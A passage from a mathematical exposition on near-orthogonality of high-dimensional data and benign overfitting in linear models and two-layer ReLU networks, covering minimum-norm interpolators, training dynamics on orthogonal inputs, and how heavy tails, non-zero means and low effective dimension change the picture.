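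Kornowski and colleagues use a bound of this kind to check that a particular network fits the training data. They require the number of flipped labels, multiplied by a high-probability bound on the largest overlap, to be at most $1/10$. If 10 of 100 labels are flipped and the allowed failure probability is 1%, this step alone needs about 300,000 dimensions. Proofs about classification with leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons keep a small slope for negative inputs, rely on similar conditions.

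### The output on a new input

Let $x$ be a new point, uniform on the sphere. The output $w\cdot x$ has mean zero and typical size $\|w\|/\sqrt d$. When the labels are independent of the inputs, $\|w\|^2$ is about $n/(1-n/d)$, so the typical output is

$$|w\cdot x|\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{d-n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac nd}\qquad\text{for } n\ll d .$$

It is a sum of $n$ terms of size about $1/\sqrt d$ with random signs, so it grows like $\sqrt n$ and not like $n$. In the example it is 0.1, compared with exactly 1 in absolute value on each training point. The chance that it exceeds one half on a new input is less than one in 100,000. (This gap can also reveal which inputs were in the training set.)

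The output on a new input can be larger than this. With 5,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is still only about 0.06, but the typical output is about 1, as large as on the training points.

Small outputs on new inputs make fitted noise harmless if some other part of the model supplies a larger output with the correct sign. A bias can do this. Suppose the true label is always $+1$, 10 of 100 labels have flipped, and the model is $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Among all interpolating models, choose the one with the smallest $\|w\|^2+b^2$. For orthogonal inputs, the coefficient of $x_i$ in $w$ is $y_i-b$, because that is what remains to fit after the bias. Minimising the norm also makes $b$ equal to the sum of these coefficients. Solving for $b$ gives

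$$b=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+1}=\frac{80}{101}\approx0.79 .$$

The correctly labelled points need corrections of only 0.21 and the flipped ones need $-1.79$, which together give $\|w\|\approx6$. In 10,000 dimensions, the output on a new input is therefore 0.79 plus a random term of typical size 0.06. The prediction is wrong only if the random term reaches 13 times its typical size, so the model is almost always right on new inputs even though it fits all ten wrong labels.

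### The same geometry hides a linear signal

The bias works because it affects every input in the same way. If the correct label depends on the input, near-orthogonality makes that dependence hard to learn. Suppose there is no noise and $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$ for an unknown vector $\beta$. The smallest-norm interpolator is then the projection of $\beta$ onto the span of the training inputs. If the input distribution is isotropic, meaning it has no preferred direction, this span is a random $n$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. The projection then keeps, on average, a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of $\beta$.

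With 100 points in 10,000 dimensions, the interpolator recovers 1% of that squared length, so the cosine of its angle with $\beta$ is about 0.1. If we use it to predict only the sign of $\beta\cdot x$, it is wrong on about 47% of new inputs, barely better than guessing.

Hastie and colleagues calculate how this loss compares with the harm from noise. They scale the inputs so that each coordinate has variance 1, write $r=\|\beta\|$, and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels. When $n$ and $d$ are both large and $d>n$, the squared prediction error, not counting noise in the new label, is

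$$r^2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}.$$

As $d/n$ grows, the noise term vanishes, but the other term approaches $r^2$, the error of always predicting zero. If $r^2\le\sigma^2$, the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every $d>n$. If $r^2=5\sigma^2$, its error over $d>n$ is lowest at $d\approx1.8n$, where it is about $3.5\sigma^2$, compared with $5\sigma^2$ for predicting zero. At that dimension $\|G-I\|$ is about 2, so the data are far from orthogonal in the matrix sense.

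The conditions that Bartlett and colleagues give for benign overfitting in linear regression also imply that the inputs need unequal variances, with a few strong directions for the signal and many weak ones for the noise. If we rescale the inputs so that the largest variance in any direction is 1, the total variance must be much smaller than $n$ for the model to learn the signal. There must also be many more than $n$ low-variance directions of comparable size, so that the model can fit the noise with little harm to its predictions. Isotropic inputs in $d$ dimensions cannot meet both conditions, because the first requires $d\ll n$ and the second $d\gg n$. In the example with the bias, the bias serves as a strong direction.

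### ReLU neurons on orthogonal inputs

A ReLU neuron can fit only the inputs on which it is active. Consider the two-layer network from earlier without biases, $N(x)=\sum_j v_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, and let $r_i=y_i-N(x_i)$ be the remaining error on example $i$. Gradient flow on the squared loss $\frac1{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$ moves the weights of neuron $j$ according to

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=\frac{v_j}{n}\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0} r_i\,x_i .$$

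If the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, taking the inner product with $x_i$ leaves only the term from example $i$. While neuron $j$ is active on $x_i$, the value $w_j\cdot x_i$ changes at rate $v_jr_i/n$, which involves no other example's error. Once the neuron is inactive on $x_i$, the value stays fixed, so the neuron can never become active on that input again.

The theorem about KKT points does not apply under the squared loss, because the parameters can converge to a finite point that depends on their initial values. Proofs therefore have to track the parameters throughout training.

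Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, did this for exactly orthogonal inputs and very small initial weights. At first the network's output is almost zero, so each error is roughly equal to the label. The neurons rotate much faster than they grow. Neurons with positive output weights that are active on every positively labelled input turn towards the sum of $y_ix_i$ over those inputs. Neurons with negative output weights that are active on every negatively labelled input turn towards the sum of $-y_ix_i$ over those inputs. The group whose sum has the larger norm grows first and fits the labels of all its inputs. The loss then stays nearly constant until the other group has grown.

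As the initial weights tend to zero, the final network tends to an interpolator with the smallest possible parameter norm. For labels $\pm1$ it computes

$$N(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}x_i\cdot x\Big)-\sigma\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}x_i\cdot x\Big).$$

Each label still has its own direction in input space, but all labels of the same sign share one neuron, or several neurons that point the same way. Sharing keeps the norm small. For 60 positive and 40 negative labels, $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ is $\sqrt{60}+\sqrt{40}\approx14.1$, compared with 100 for a network with a separate neuron for each point and 20 for the linear interpolator $\sum_iy_ix_i$, which two ReLU neurons can reproduce. Training therefore does not lead to a linear function merely because one fits the data.

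This result needs an enormous network because some neuron with a positive output weight must start out active on all the positively labelled inputs. With 60 such inputs, each neuron meets both conditions with probability $2^{-61}$, so it would take about two quintillion neurons to expect one that does. Boursier and colleagues say their analysis extends to overlaps no larger than about the scale of the initial weights, but that scale has to shrink exponentially with $n$. Since random overlaps have size $1/\sqrt d$, the extension would cover random data only if $d$ were exponential in $n$.

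Gradient flow needs the exponential width to reach the global minimum reliably. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) shows this for orthogonal inputs and a small penalty on the squared parameter norm. If $n^*$ is the number of labels with the more common sign, gradient flow misses the global minimum of the penalised loss with probability at least $1-m2^{-n^*}$, whatever the scale of the initial weights. With 60 positive labels and a million neurons, the chance of reaching the minimum is below one in a trillion. This happens because the two activation patterns that the best solution requires are almost certainly absent at the start, and training on orthogonal inputs cannot create them.

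Fitting the labels requires far fewer neurons than reaching the smallest norm. Each example needs only one neuron that is initially active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets both requirements with probability $\tfrac14$, so with $n$ examples and $m$ neurons, the probability that some example has no such neuron is at most $n(3/4)^m$. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, conclude that $4\log(n/\varepsilon)$ neurons suffice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, which gives 37 neurons for 100 examples and a 1% chance of failure. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the network also needs at least on the order of $\log n$ neurons, because an example that starts without a suitable neuron never gets one.

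Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, worked out which interpolator these smaller networks reach when the initial weights are very small. Neurons grow to full size one at a time. Each one fits all the unfitted examples of its own sign on which it is active, then stops changing. The remaining neurons turn towards the examples still unfitted, and the loss plateaus until the next neuron grows. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 orthogonal inputs, the loss dropped at the times their algorithm had predicted from the data and initial weights alone.

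The resulting norm is only about 2.4 times the minimum, or 34 in the example with 100 points. A random neuron is active on about half of the remaining examples of its sign, so successive neurons fit roughly $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac18$ and so on of the original number. A neuron that fits $k$ labels of size 1 contributes $\sqrt k$ to $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, and summing these contributions gives the factor of 2.4. Town and colleagues' theorem has a factor of 5 for labels $\pm1$. Its guarantee only becomes meaningful for huge datasets, because the bound on the failure probability has the form $e^{-c\bar n^{1/8}}$, where $\bar n$ is the size of the smaller class, and $\bar n^{1/8}$ is only 5.6 when $\bar n$ is a million.

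### ReLU neurons on nearly orthogonal inputs

When overlaps are not exactly zero, the error on one example also pushes neurons towards or away from other examples, and could switch off the only neuron able to fit one of them. Dana and colleagues prove that this does not stop training if, for inputs of length 1 and labels $\pm1$,

$$\|G-I\|<\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

This condition is stricter than requiring a small matrix error, but it avoids the logarithm in the worst-case condition. Random inputs satisfy it when $d$ is at least a constant times $n^2$. For 100 points, the threshold is about 42,000 dimensions, using the approximate formula for the matrix error. At 10,000 dimensions the error is 0.21, which is above the limit of 0.1.

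The proof considers one example at a time. Suppose $y_i=1$. If the network's output at $x_i$ is positive, some neuron with a positive output weight must be active there. If the output is zero or negative, the example's own error is at least 1 and pushes such neurons towards $x_i$. The errors on all $n$ examples form a vector of length at most about $\sqrt n$, so the combined push from the other examples is at most about $\|G-I\|\sqrt n$, which is less than 1. The example's own push is therefore larger, and the most active neuron with a positive output weight cannot become inactive at $x_i$. As a result, the loss keeps falling exponentially, at a rate of at least order $1/n$.

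The theorem also assumes that every output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's input weights, which prevents output weights from changing sign. Standard initialisation in the software library PyTorch does not satisfy this assumption, but the theorem holds for both small and large initial weights.

In experiments, training succeeded with far more data than the theorem covers. With $d=100$ and a number of neurons proportional to $\log n$, the networks reached zero loss with high probability for up to about 2,900 random examples and almost never did for more than 3,100. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to $d$, not $\sqrt d$. Near-orthogonality is one way to guarantee that training fits the data, but it is clearly not necessary for these networks, because 2,900 inputs in 100 dimensions are far from orthogonal in the matrix sense.

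Dana and colleagues do not identify which interpolator training reaches. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify it in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* for ordinary gradient descent on high-dimensional random data, mainly for networks with one or two neurons. In the two-neuron network, one output weight is fixed at $+1$ and the other at $-1$. Both neurons start with small weights that make them active on every training input.

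They prove that, with such an initialisation and a suitable step size, the activation pattern stops changing after one step. The positive neuron stays active on the positively labelled inputs and becomes inactive on the negatively labelled ones, while the negative neuron does the opposite. From then on, each neuron performs linear regression on its own group of examples. The result requires two measures of effective dimension to be large. If $\lambda$ lists the variances along the data's principal directions, $\|\lambda\|_1^2/\|\lambda\|_2^2$ must be at least of order $n^2$ and $\|\lambda\|_1/\|\lambda\|_\infty$ at least of order $n^{1.5}$. Both equal $d$ for isotropic data.

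The smallest-norm solution is slightly different. With one neuron, it is the smallest-norm linear fit to all the positively labelled inputs and a data-dependent subset of the negatively labelled ones, with the negative labels replaced by zero. Lai and colleagues prove that the distance between the weights found by gradient descent and the smallest-norm weights is of order $\sqrt{n/\|\lambda\|_1}$ when both classes make up a fixed share of the data.

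They describe the two solutions as very close in high dimensions, but this depends on the scale of the inputs. Here $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the average squared length of an input. If each coordinate has variance 1, then $\|\lambda\|_1 = d$ and the distance between the solutions is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is small. But the smallest-norm weights also have length of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. If the inputs have length 1, the distance and the length of the weights are both of order $\sqrt n$. So the distance does not shrink relative to the length of the weights as the dimension grows.

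The gap comes from the first step of training. The positive neuron starts out active on the negatively labelled inputs, so the first step pushes its weights away from them by an amount proportional to the step size. The neuron then becomes inactive on those inputs, and no later step removes the extra component. Because the neuron outputs zero on those training inputs, the extra component has no effect there. On a new input, it changes $w\cdot x$ by order $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the output stays small even though the weights are not close to the smallest-norm solution.

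## Which other distributions share the property, and which do not?

The sphere is convenient, but the proof for it does not depend on the sphere itself. Kornowski and colleagues remark that they use only two facts about the inputs. Let $X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix whose rows are the training inputs, so that $XX^\top$ is their Gram matrix. The facts are:

1. the inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$ of distinct inputs all tend to zero as $d$ grows;
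2. the norm $\|XX^\top\|$ stays below a constant that does not depend on $n$.

They conclude that the theorem extends to other isotropic distributions, such as the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on the unit ball.

The first fact limits how much fitting one point disturbs the others. The second limits the outputs of a single weight vector. Every $w$ satisfies $\sum_i(w\cdot x_i)^2\le\|XX^\top\|\,\|w\|^2$, so if the norm of the Gram matrix is bounded, a short weight vector cannot produce large outputs on many training inputs at once. A network that fits many labels without relying on its biases must therefore have large weights.

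The first fact, as stated, is too weak for the proof. The proof requires the number of flipped labels times the largest inner product to be at most $1/10$, so for a fixed noise rate the inner products must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. It also relies on every input having length 1. These stronger conditions imply the second fact, because the norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest absolute row sum. With 10% of labels flipped, that sum is at most 2.

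### Gaussian inputs and the solid ball

If the coordinates of $x$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $1/d$, then the direction $x/\|x\|$ is uniform on the sphere and independent of the length $\|x\|$. The overlaps therefore have the same distribution as on the sphere, and only the lengths need checking.

The squared length is a sum of $d$ independent terms with mean 1 and variance $2/d$, and for $0<\varepsilon<1$ it satisfies

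$$\Pr\big(\big|\|x\|^2-1\big|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

For 100 points in 10,000 dimensions, the lengths are typically all within about 2% of 1. Unequal lengths multiply the norm of the Gram matrix by at most the square of the largest length. The norm was about 1.21 for points on the sphere, so here it is at most about 1.26.

For a vector drawn uniformly from the solid unit ball, the direction is again uniform and independent of the length. The ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$ contains a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^d\le e^{-d\varepsilon}$ of the volume, so almost every vector ends within a few multiples of $1/d$ of the surface. The shortest of 100 such vectors in 10,000 dimensions typically has length 0.9995.

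A standard Gaussian, strictly speaking, has variance 1 in each coordinate, which makes the typical length $\sqrt d$ and the typical inner product $\sqrt d$ as well. The proof by Kornowski and colleagues in fact draws the new input with variance $1/d$. This rescaling leaves every angle alone, but it matters a great deal in a model with a bias. In the linear model from the previous section, which had a bias of 0.79 and was almost always right, suppose that the 100 inputs have length 100 instead of 1. Tiny weights then already produce large outputs, so the smallest-norm solution hardly uses the bias:

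$$b=\frac{\sum_iy_i}{d+n}=\frac{80}{10{,}100}\approx0.008 .$$

The output on a new input is now 0.008 plus a random term of typical size 0.1, so the model is wrong about 47% of the time.

### Independent coordinates

Rotational symmetry is not essential. If every coordinate is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability, every input has length exactly 1, and the overlap of two inputs is the average of $d$ independent random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound for sums of bounded independent variables, gives

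$$\Pr(|x\cdot x'|\ge\varepsilon)\le2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2},$$

which is the same bound as on the sphere. The limits on the largest overlap that followed from the union bound carry over unchanged.

More generally, the coordinates can be independent and sub-Gaussian. A variable $Z$ is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal variable, so that $\Pr(|Z|\ge t)\le2e^{-t^2/s^2}$ for some $s$. Bounded and normal variables both qualify. Suppose each coordinate has mean zero and variance $1/d$, and $s$ is at most a fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt d$. For a given $x'$, the inner product $x\cdot x'$ is a weighted sum of independent terms, and the squared length is also a sum of independent terms. Each deviates from its mean by more than $\varepsilon\le1$ with probability at most $Ce^{-cd\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $d$. With high probability, the Gram matrix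 is within a constant times $\sqrt{n/d}+n/d$ of the identity. So these inputs behave like points on the sphere, up to constants.

### What isotropy gives by itself

An isotropic distribution has mean zero and the same variance in every direction, but its coordinates can depend on each other in complicated ways. To see how much isotropy guarantees, scale the inputs so that their covariance is the identity matrix. For two independent samples,

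$$\mathbb E\big[(x\cdot x')^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[x^\top\,\mathbb E[x'x'^\top]\,x\big]=\mathbb E\|x\|^2=d .$$

Inner products therefore have typical size $\sqrt d$, while squared lengths average $d$. If the squared lengths are also close to $d$ for most samples, a typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, as on the sphere.

However, the lengths need not be close to their average, and when they aren't, even typical pairs can be far from orthogonal. Suppose 99% of samples come from a Gaussian in one fixed plane, and the other 1% from a Gaussian in the remaining $d-2$ dimensions. If the rare samples have 99 times as much variance in each of their directions, the distribution is isotropic. Yet about 98% of pairs lie in the same plane, where every angle is equally likely. The squared lengths still average $d$, but only because the rare samples are very long.

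Even when all points have the same length, isotropy gives only a weak bound on the largest overlap. By Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound, the probability that some overlap among $n$ points exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $n^2/(2d\varepsilon^2)$, and this bound is small only if $d$ is much larger than $n^2$. For 100 points, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 1% chance of failure, this argument requires about 50 million dimensions, compared with about 2,800 for points on the sphere. If the overlaps must be below $1/n$, as in the proof for noisy labels, it requires $d$ to be much larger than $n^4$.

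Some distributions require $d\gg n^2$ for all pairs to be nearly orthogonal with high probability, so the condition is not just a weakness of Chebyshev's inequality. One example is a vector $x$ of length $\sqrt d$ along a randomly chosen coordinate axis, with a random sign. The covariance is the identity and all lengths are equal. Two samples are exactly orthogonal with probability $1-1/d$, and otherwise they lie on the same line. As in the birthday problem, a repeated axis becomes likely once $n$ reaches about $\sqrt d$. With $d=10{,}000$, the chance of a repeat is about 39% for 100 samples and passes one half at 119. On average, half of the repeats also have the same sign, which makes the two inputs identical. If label noise has flipped exactly one of their labels, no model can fit both.

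In the same example, with 1,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, we expect about 50 pairs to share an axis, so the first of the two facts that began this section fails badly. If we rescale the samples to length 1, the norm of the Gram matrix equals the largest number of samples on any one axis. That number is typically 3, so the second fact still holds.

### A random overall scale

Multiplying each point $u_i$ on the unit sphere by an independent positive random number $g_i$ keeps the distribution isotropic and every angle the same, but makes the lengths differ. For example, if $g_i$ is 3 with probability 0.1 and $1/3$ otherwise, the average squared length stays at 1.

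To correct the output at $x_i$ by an amount $a$ along its own direction, a linear model adds $a\,x_i/\|x_i\|^2$ to its weights. At another input $x$ with overlap $t$, the output then changes by

$$a\,t\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|x_i\|}.$$

For inputs of equal length, this is $at$. In the example, fitting a wrong label on a short input disturbs a long input nine times as much. The norm of the Gram matrix is at least the largest $g_i^2$, so if $g$ is unbounded, the second fact can fail as $n$ grows, even though all the overlaps are tiny.

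### A non-zero mean

If all inputs share a component $\mu$, adding dimensions does not make them orthogonal. Write $x_i=\mu+z_i$, where the $z_i$ have length about 1 and are nearly orthogonal to each other and to $\mu$. Then every inner product is close to $\|\mu\|^2$, and every overlap is close to

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{1+\|\mu\|^2}.$$

Inputs whose coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a crude model of pixel brightness, are not nearly orthogonal. Each coordinate has mean $1/2$ and mean square $1/3$, so the overlap of two inputs tends to $3/4$ as the dimension grows, which corresponds to an angle of about 41°. Subtracting the mean from the data restores near-orthogonality.

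The mean also raises the norm of the Gram matrix to about $1+n\|\mu\|^2$. Both facts hold at the rates the proof uses only if $\|\mu\|^2$ is at most of order $1/n$. A common component is not harmful in itself, however. For example, a coordinate that always equals 1 gives the data a large mean but acts as a bias, which can make fitted noise harmless.

### Effective dimension

Data can also lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates. If the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere of a 10-dimensional subspace, their typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ whether they have 10 coordinates or 10,000. The Gram matrix of 100 such inputs has trace 100 and at most 10 non-zero eigenvalues, so its norm is at least 10.

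A single formula covers this case and less extreme ones. Let the inputs have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, with variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ along its principal directions. The calculation for isotropic data now gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(x\cdot x')^2\big]=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)=\|\Sigma\|_F^2=\sum_k\lambda_k^2,\qquad \mathbb E\|x\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)=\sum_k\lambda_k .$$

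If lengths concentrate, the typical overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\|\Sigma\|_F^2}$$

is the effective dimension. It equals $k$ for data with equal variance in $k$ directions and none in the rest.

One dominant direction can drastically reduce the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$. For example, if 9,999 of 10,000 directions have variance 1 and the last has variance 1,000, the last holds only 9% of the total variance, but $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 120. In general, if one direction holds a share $s$ of the variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is at most $1/s^2$.

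The norm of the Gram matrix depends on a second measure, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\|\Sigma\|$, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It is often called the effective rank. It never exceeds $d_{\text{eff}}$, and its square is never less than $d_{\text{eff}}$. In the example it is 11. For Gaussian inputs rescaled to average squared length 1, the difference between the Gram matrix and the identity has norm at most a constant times

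$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d_{\text{eff}}}}+\frac{n}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\|\Sigma\|}$$

with high probability. For 100 inputs from the example, the typical overlap is only 0.09, but the norm of the Gram matrix is about 10, because all the inputs vary along the dominant direction and their small overlaps add up. Both measures must be much larger than $n$ before the Gram matrix is close to the identity.

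### How much do heavy tails cost?

Most of the earlier theory of benign overfitting in linear classification assumed sub-Gaussian inputs with roughly equal lengths. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, replaced both assumptions with much weaker ones. Their inputs have the form $x=y\mu+z$, where $y$ is the true label, $\mu$ is a fixed signal and $z$ is random. The vectors $z_i$ have to be nearly orthogonal to each other and to $\mu$, while the inputs themselves need not be. The model for the random part is

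$$z=g\,W\xi .$$

- The vector $\xi$ has $d$ independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. For some $r$ with $2<r\le4$, they satisfy $\mathbb E|\xi_j|^r\le K$.
- The fixed matrix $W$ mixes the coordinates and gives $z$ the covariance $\Sigma=WW^\top$.
- The random scale $g>0$ is independent of $\xi$, with $\mathbb E[g^2]=1$. For some $k$ with $2<k\le4$, $\mathbb E[g^{-k}]$ is finite, which makes very short inputs rare. A moment $\mathbb E[g^\ell]$ with $\ell\ge2$, also finite, limits the longest ones.

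Let $G$ be the Gram matrix of the vectors $z_i$ after rescaling each to length 1. In the notation used here, their Lemma 3.1 concerns the quantity

$$\varepsilon=C\Big(\frac n\delta\Big)^{2/r}\frac{\max\{d^{\,2/r-1/2},\,n^{2/r}\}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $C$ depends only on $r$ and $K$. If $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$, then $\|G-I\|\le\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-5\delta$, and the lengths satisfy the averages that the later theorems use. Hashimoto and colleagues describe $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\|\Sigma\|_F$ as the replacement for the dimension when the data are not isotropic. It is the square root of $d_{\text{eff}}$, so for isotropic data it equals $\sqrt d$ and not $d$.

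The scale $g$ does not appear in the bound on $\|G-I\|$, because it cancels when we divide each $z_i$ by its length. Requiring a linear model to satisfy $w\cdot z_i=y_i$ is the same as requiring

$$w\cdot\frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|}=\frac{y_i}{\|z_i\|},$$

so a linear fit to inputs of unequal length is a fit to unit vectors with unequal labels. The shortest inputs have the largest rescaled labels and could dominate the weights. The moment condition on $1/g$ prevents this by controlling the average of $1/\|z_i\|^2$. The longest inputs have the smallest rescaled labels, which interference from the other points can most easily swamp, so longer inputs require smaller overlaps. Not all lengths are free to vary, though. The proof of the lemma still shows that the vectors $W\xi_i$ have nearly equal lengths, and only the factor $g$ can spread them out.

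For isotropic data, ignoring constants and the dependence on $\delta$, the condition $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$ becomes

$$d\gtrsim\max\big\{n^{8/r},\,n^{2/(r-2)}\big\}.$$

The table compares this with the sub-Gaussian case, where Hashimoto and colleagues need a dimension of only order $n$ to control the Gram matrix.

| Assumption on the coordinates of $\xi$ | Dimension needed, up to constants | Value at $n=100$ |
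|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | $n$ | $10^2$ |
| Finite moment of order 4 | $n^2$ | $10^4$ |
| Finite moment of order 3 | $n^{8/3}$ | $2.2\times10^5$ |
| Finite moment of order 2.5 | $n^4$ | $10^8$ |
| Finite moment of order 2.2 | $n^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |

Some of this requirement on $d$ comes from the method of proof. The lemma bounds inner products and lengths together, using moments of order $r/2$. The inner products have finite variance whenever the coordinates do, so applying Markov's inequality to their squares bounds them once $d$ is much larger than $n^2/\delta$, whatever the value of $r$. Bounding the lengths separately would then lower the requirement for $r=3$ from $n^{8/3}$ to $n^2$, but would not help for $r\le8/3$.

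The power $n^{2/(r-2)}$ arises because a single large coordinate can make a vector unusually long. If moments beyond order $r$ are infinite, the largest of the $nd$ coordinates in the dataset can be about $(nd)^{1/r}$. When $d$ is below $n^{2/(r-2)}$, the square of this coordinate exceeds $d$, the average squared length of a vector.

The constants are also very large. For isotropic Gaussian data, with $r=4$, $K=3$, $n=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula requires about 4.3 billion dimensions to guarantee $\|G-I\|\le\tfrac12$ with 95% probability. About 2,000 dimensions are enough according to the approximate formula for random points on the sphere. The lemma is useful because of the range of distributions it covers, but it is a poor guide to how many dimensions a particular one needs.

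For noisy labels, an error of one half in the Gram matrix is too large for the general theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues. When the inputs have equal lengths, the theorem requires $\|G-I\|$ to be at most about $p/(2\sqrt n)$, among other conditions. At $n=100$ and $p=0.1$ this bound is 0.005, and meeting it on the sphere would take about 16 million dimensions. Hashimoto and colleagues also report simulations suggesting that benign overfitting fails when the inputs have fewer than two finite moments, but they leave a proof open.

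### Near-orthogonality under other norms

Gradient descent on a linear model minimises Euclidean length, but other training algorithms can favour other norms. Adam, for example, leads in some settings to the interpolator whose largest weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study linear regression for such norms. They assume that the input coordinates are independent, mean-zero and sub-Gaussian, with variances that can differ, and that the label noise is also independent and sub-Gaussian.

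Like Bartlett and colleagues, they separate a small block of signal coordinates from a large block that the model uses to fit noise, so they do not require the whole input to be nearly orthogonal. A few dominant directions are harmless if they belong to the signal block. In the example with one direction of variance 1,000, moving that direction to the signal block raises the effective dimension of the large block from about 120 to 9,999.

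The condition on the noise-fitting block generalises the closeness of the Gram matrix to the identity. It requires the size of $\sum_ic_ix_i$, restricted to the block, to be close to a fixed constant times $\sqrt{\sum_ic_i^2}$ for all coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_n$ at once. Size is measured in the dual of the norm that training minimises. If that norm is Euclidean, so is its dual, and the condition is equivalent to the Gram matrix being close to a multiple of the identity. For the norm $(\sum_k|w_k|^a)^{1/a}$, the dual has the same form with an exponent $b$ that satisfies $1/a+1/b=1$.

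Gaussian inputs meet this condition because every combination with the same $\sum_ic_i^2$ has the same distribution. For other distributions, Barzilai and Shamir use the central limit theorem, which makes a combination approximately Gaussian if no single coefficient dominates. They then show that such combinations are enough for the proof. Ignoring logarithms, the block must contain many more than $n^{\max\{1,b/2\}}$ coordinates. For Euclidean length, where $a=b=2$, this threshold is the familiar $n$. At $a=1.1$ it is $n^{5.5}$, and the exponent grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1.

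At $a=1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute weights and the dual norm is the size of the largest coordinate, the result can fail completely for random sign vectors. Suppose the block has more than about $2n\,2^n$ coordinates, each equal to $\pm s$. Every pattern of $n$ signs then probably occurs in some coordinate across the training set, including the signs of $c_1,\dots,c_n$. The largest coordinate of the combination is therefore $s\sum_i|c_i|$, which is not close to any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{\sum_ic_i^2}$. As a result, the interpolator's signal weight is mainly the one that makes the largest training residual small, and a few extreme noise values can pull it far from the truth.

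Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for a suitable sub-Gaussian noise distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared prediction error is at least $\sigma^2(\log n)/9$ with probability at least 1/5. The true weights in their example are all zero, so always predicting zero would have no error beyond the noise. With 20 training points, the example has about 42 million coordinates and a typical overlap of about 0.00015 within the block. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and equally small overlaps do give benign overfitting under this norm.

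## How does the proof for noisy labels on the sphere work?

A bias affects every input equally, while a weight vector can produce large outputs on many nearly orthogonal inputs only if it is long. Kornowski and colleagues use this difference in their proof. Suppose the correct label is always $+1$ and a small fraction of the training labels are wrong. The networks that fit such data with the smallest parameter norm produce much of the $+1$ output with their biases and need their weights mainly to fit the wrong labels. The weights contribute almost nothing on a new input, so the network predicts $+1$.

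### The theorem

The $n$ training inputs are independent and uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and noise flips each label from $+1$ to $-1$ with probability $p$. The best classifier ignores the input, so the only difficulty is the noise.

The network is the two-layer ReLU network with biases from earlier, and the proof compares networks by their squared norm,

$$\|\theta\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|w_j\|^2+v_j^2+b_j^2\big).$$

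Let $\theta^*$ be a max-margin solution, which has the smallest squared norm among all networks with $y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge1$ at every training point. Theorem 4.1 states that there are universal constants $c_1,\dots,c_4>0$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the clean test error is at most $\varepsilon$ if

1. $p\le c_1$;
2. $n\ge c_2\log(1/\delta)/p$;
3. $d\ge c_3\,n^2\log(n/\varepsilon)\log(n/\delta)$;
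4. $\theta$ is a KKT point of the max-margin problem;
5. $\|\theta\|^2\le\dfrac{c_4}{\sqrt p}\,\|\theta^*\|^2$.

If we hold $p$ fixed and set $\varepsilon=\delta=1/n$, the third assumption requires $d$ to be of order $n^2(\log n)^2$, and the clean test error tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the overfitting is benign. For a fixed training set size, $\varepsilon$ enters this assumption only through a logarithm, so the bound on the error falls exponentially with $d$. The number of neurons $m$ does not matter, as long as the network can interpolate.

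The fifth assumption is the strongest. Gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point once the loss is low enough, but that result does not bound how far the KKT point's norm is from the optimum.

The proof uses three properties of the training set, which hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $I_+$ and $I_-$ be the sets of training points with labels $+1$ and $-1$.

- Every overlap is at most $\sqrt{2\log(3n^2/\delta)/d}$ in size.
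- The Gram matrix satisfies $\|XX^\top\|\le C$ for a constant $C$.
- At most $\tfrac32pn$ labels are wrong, so $|I_-|\le\tfrac32pn$.

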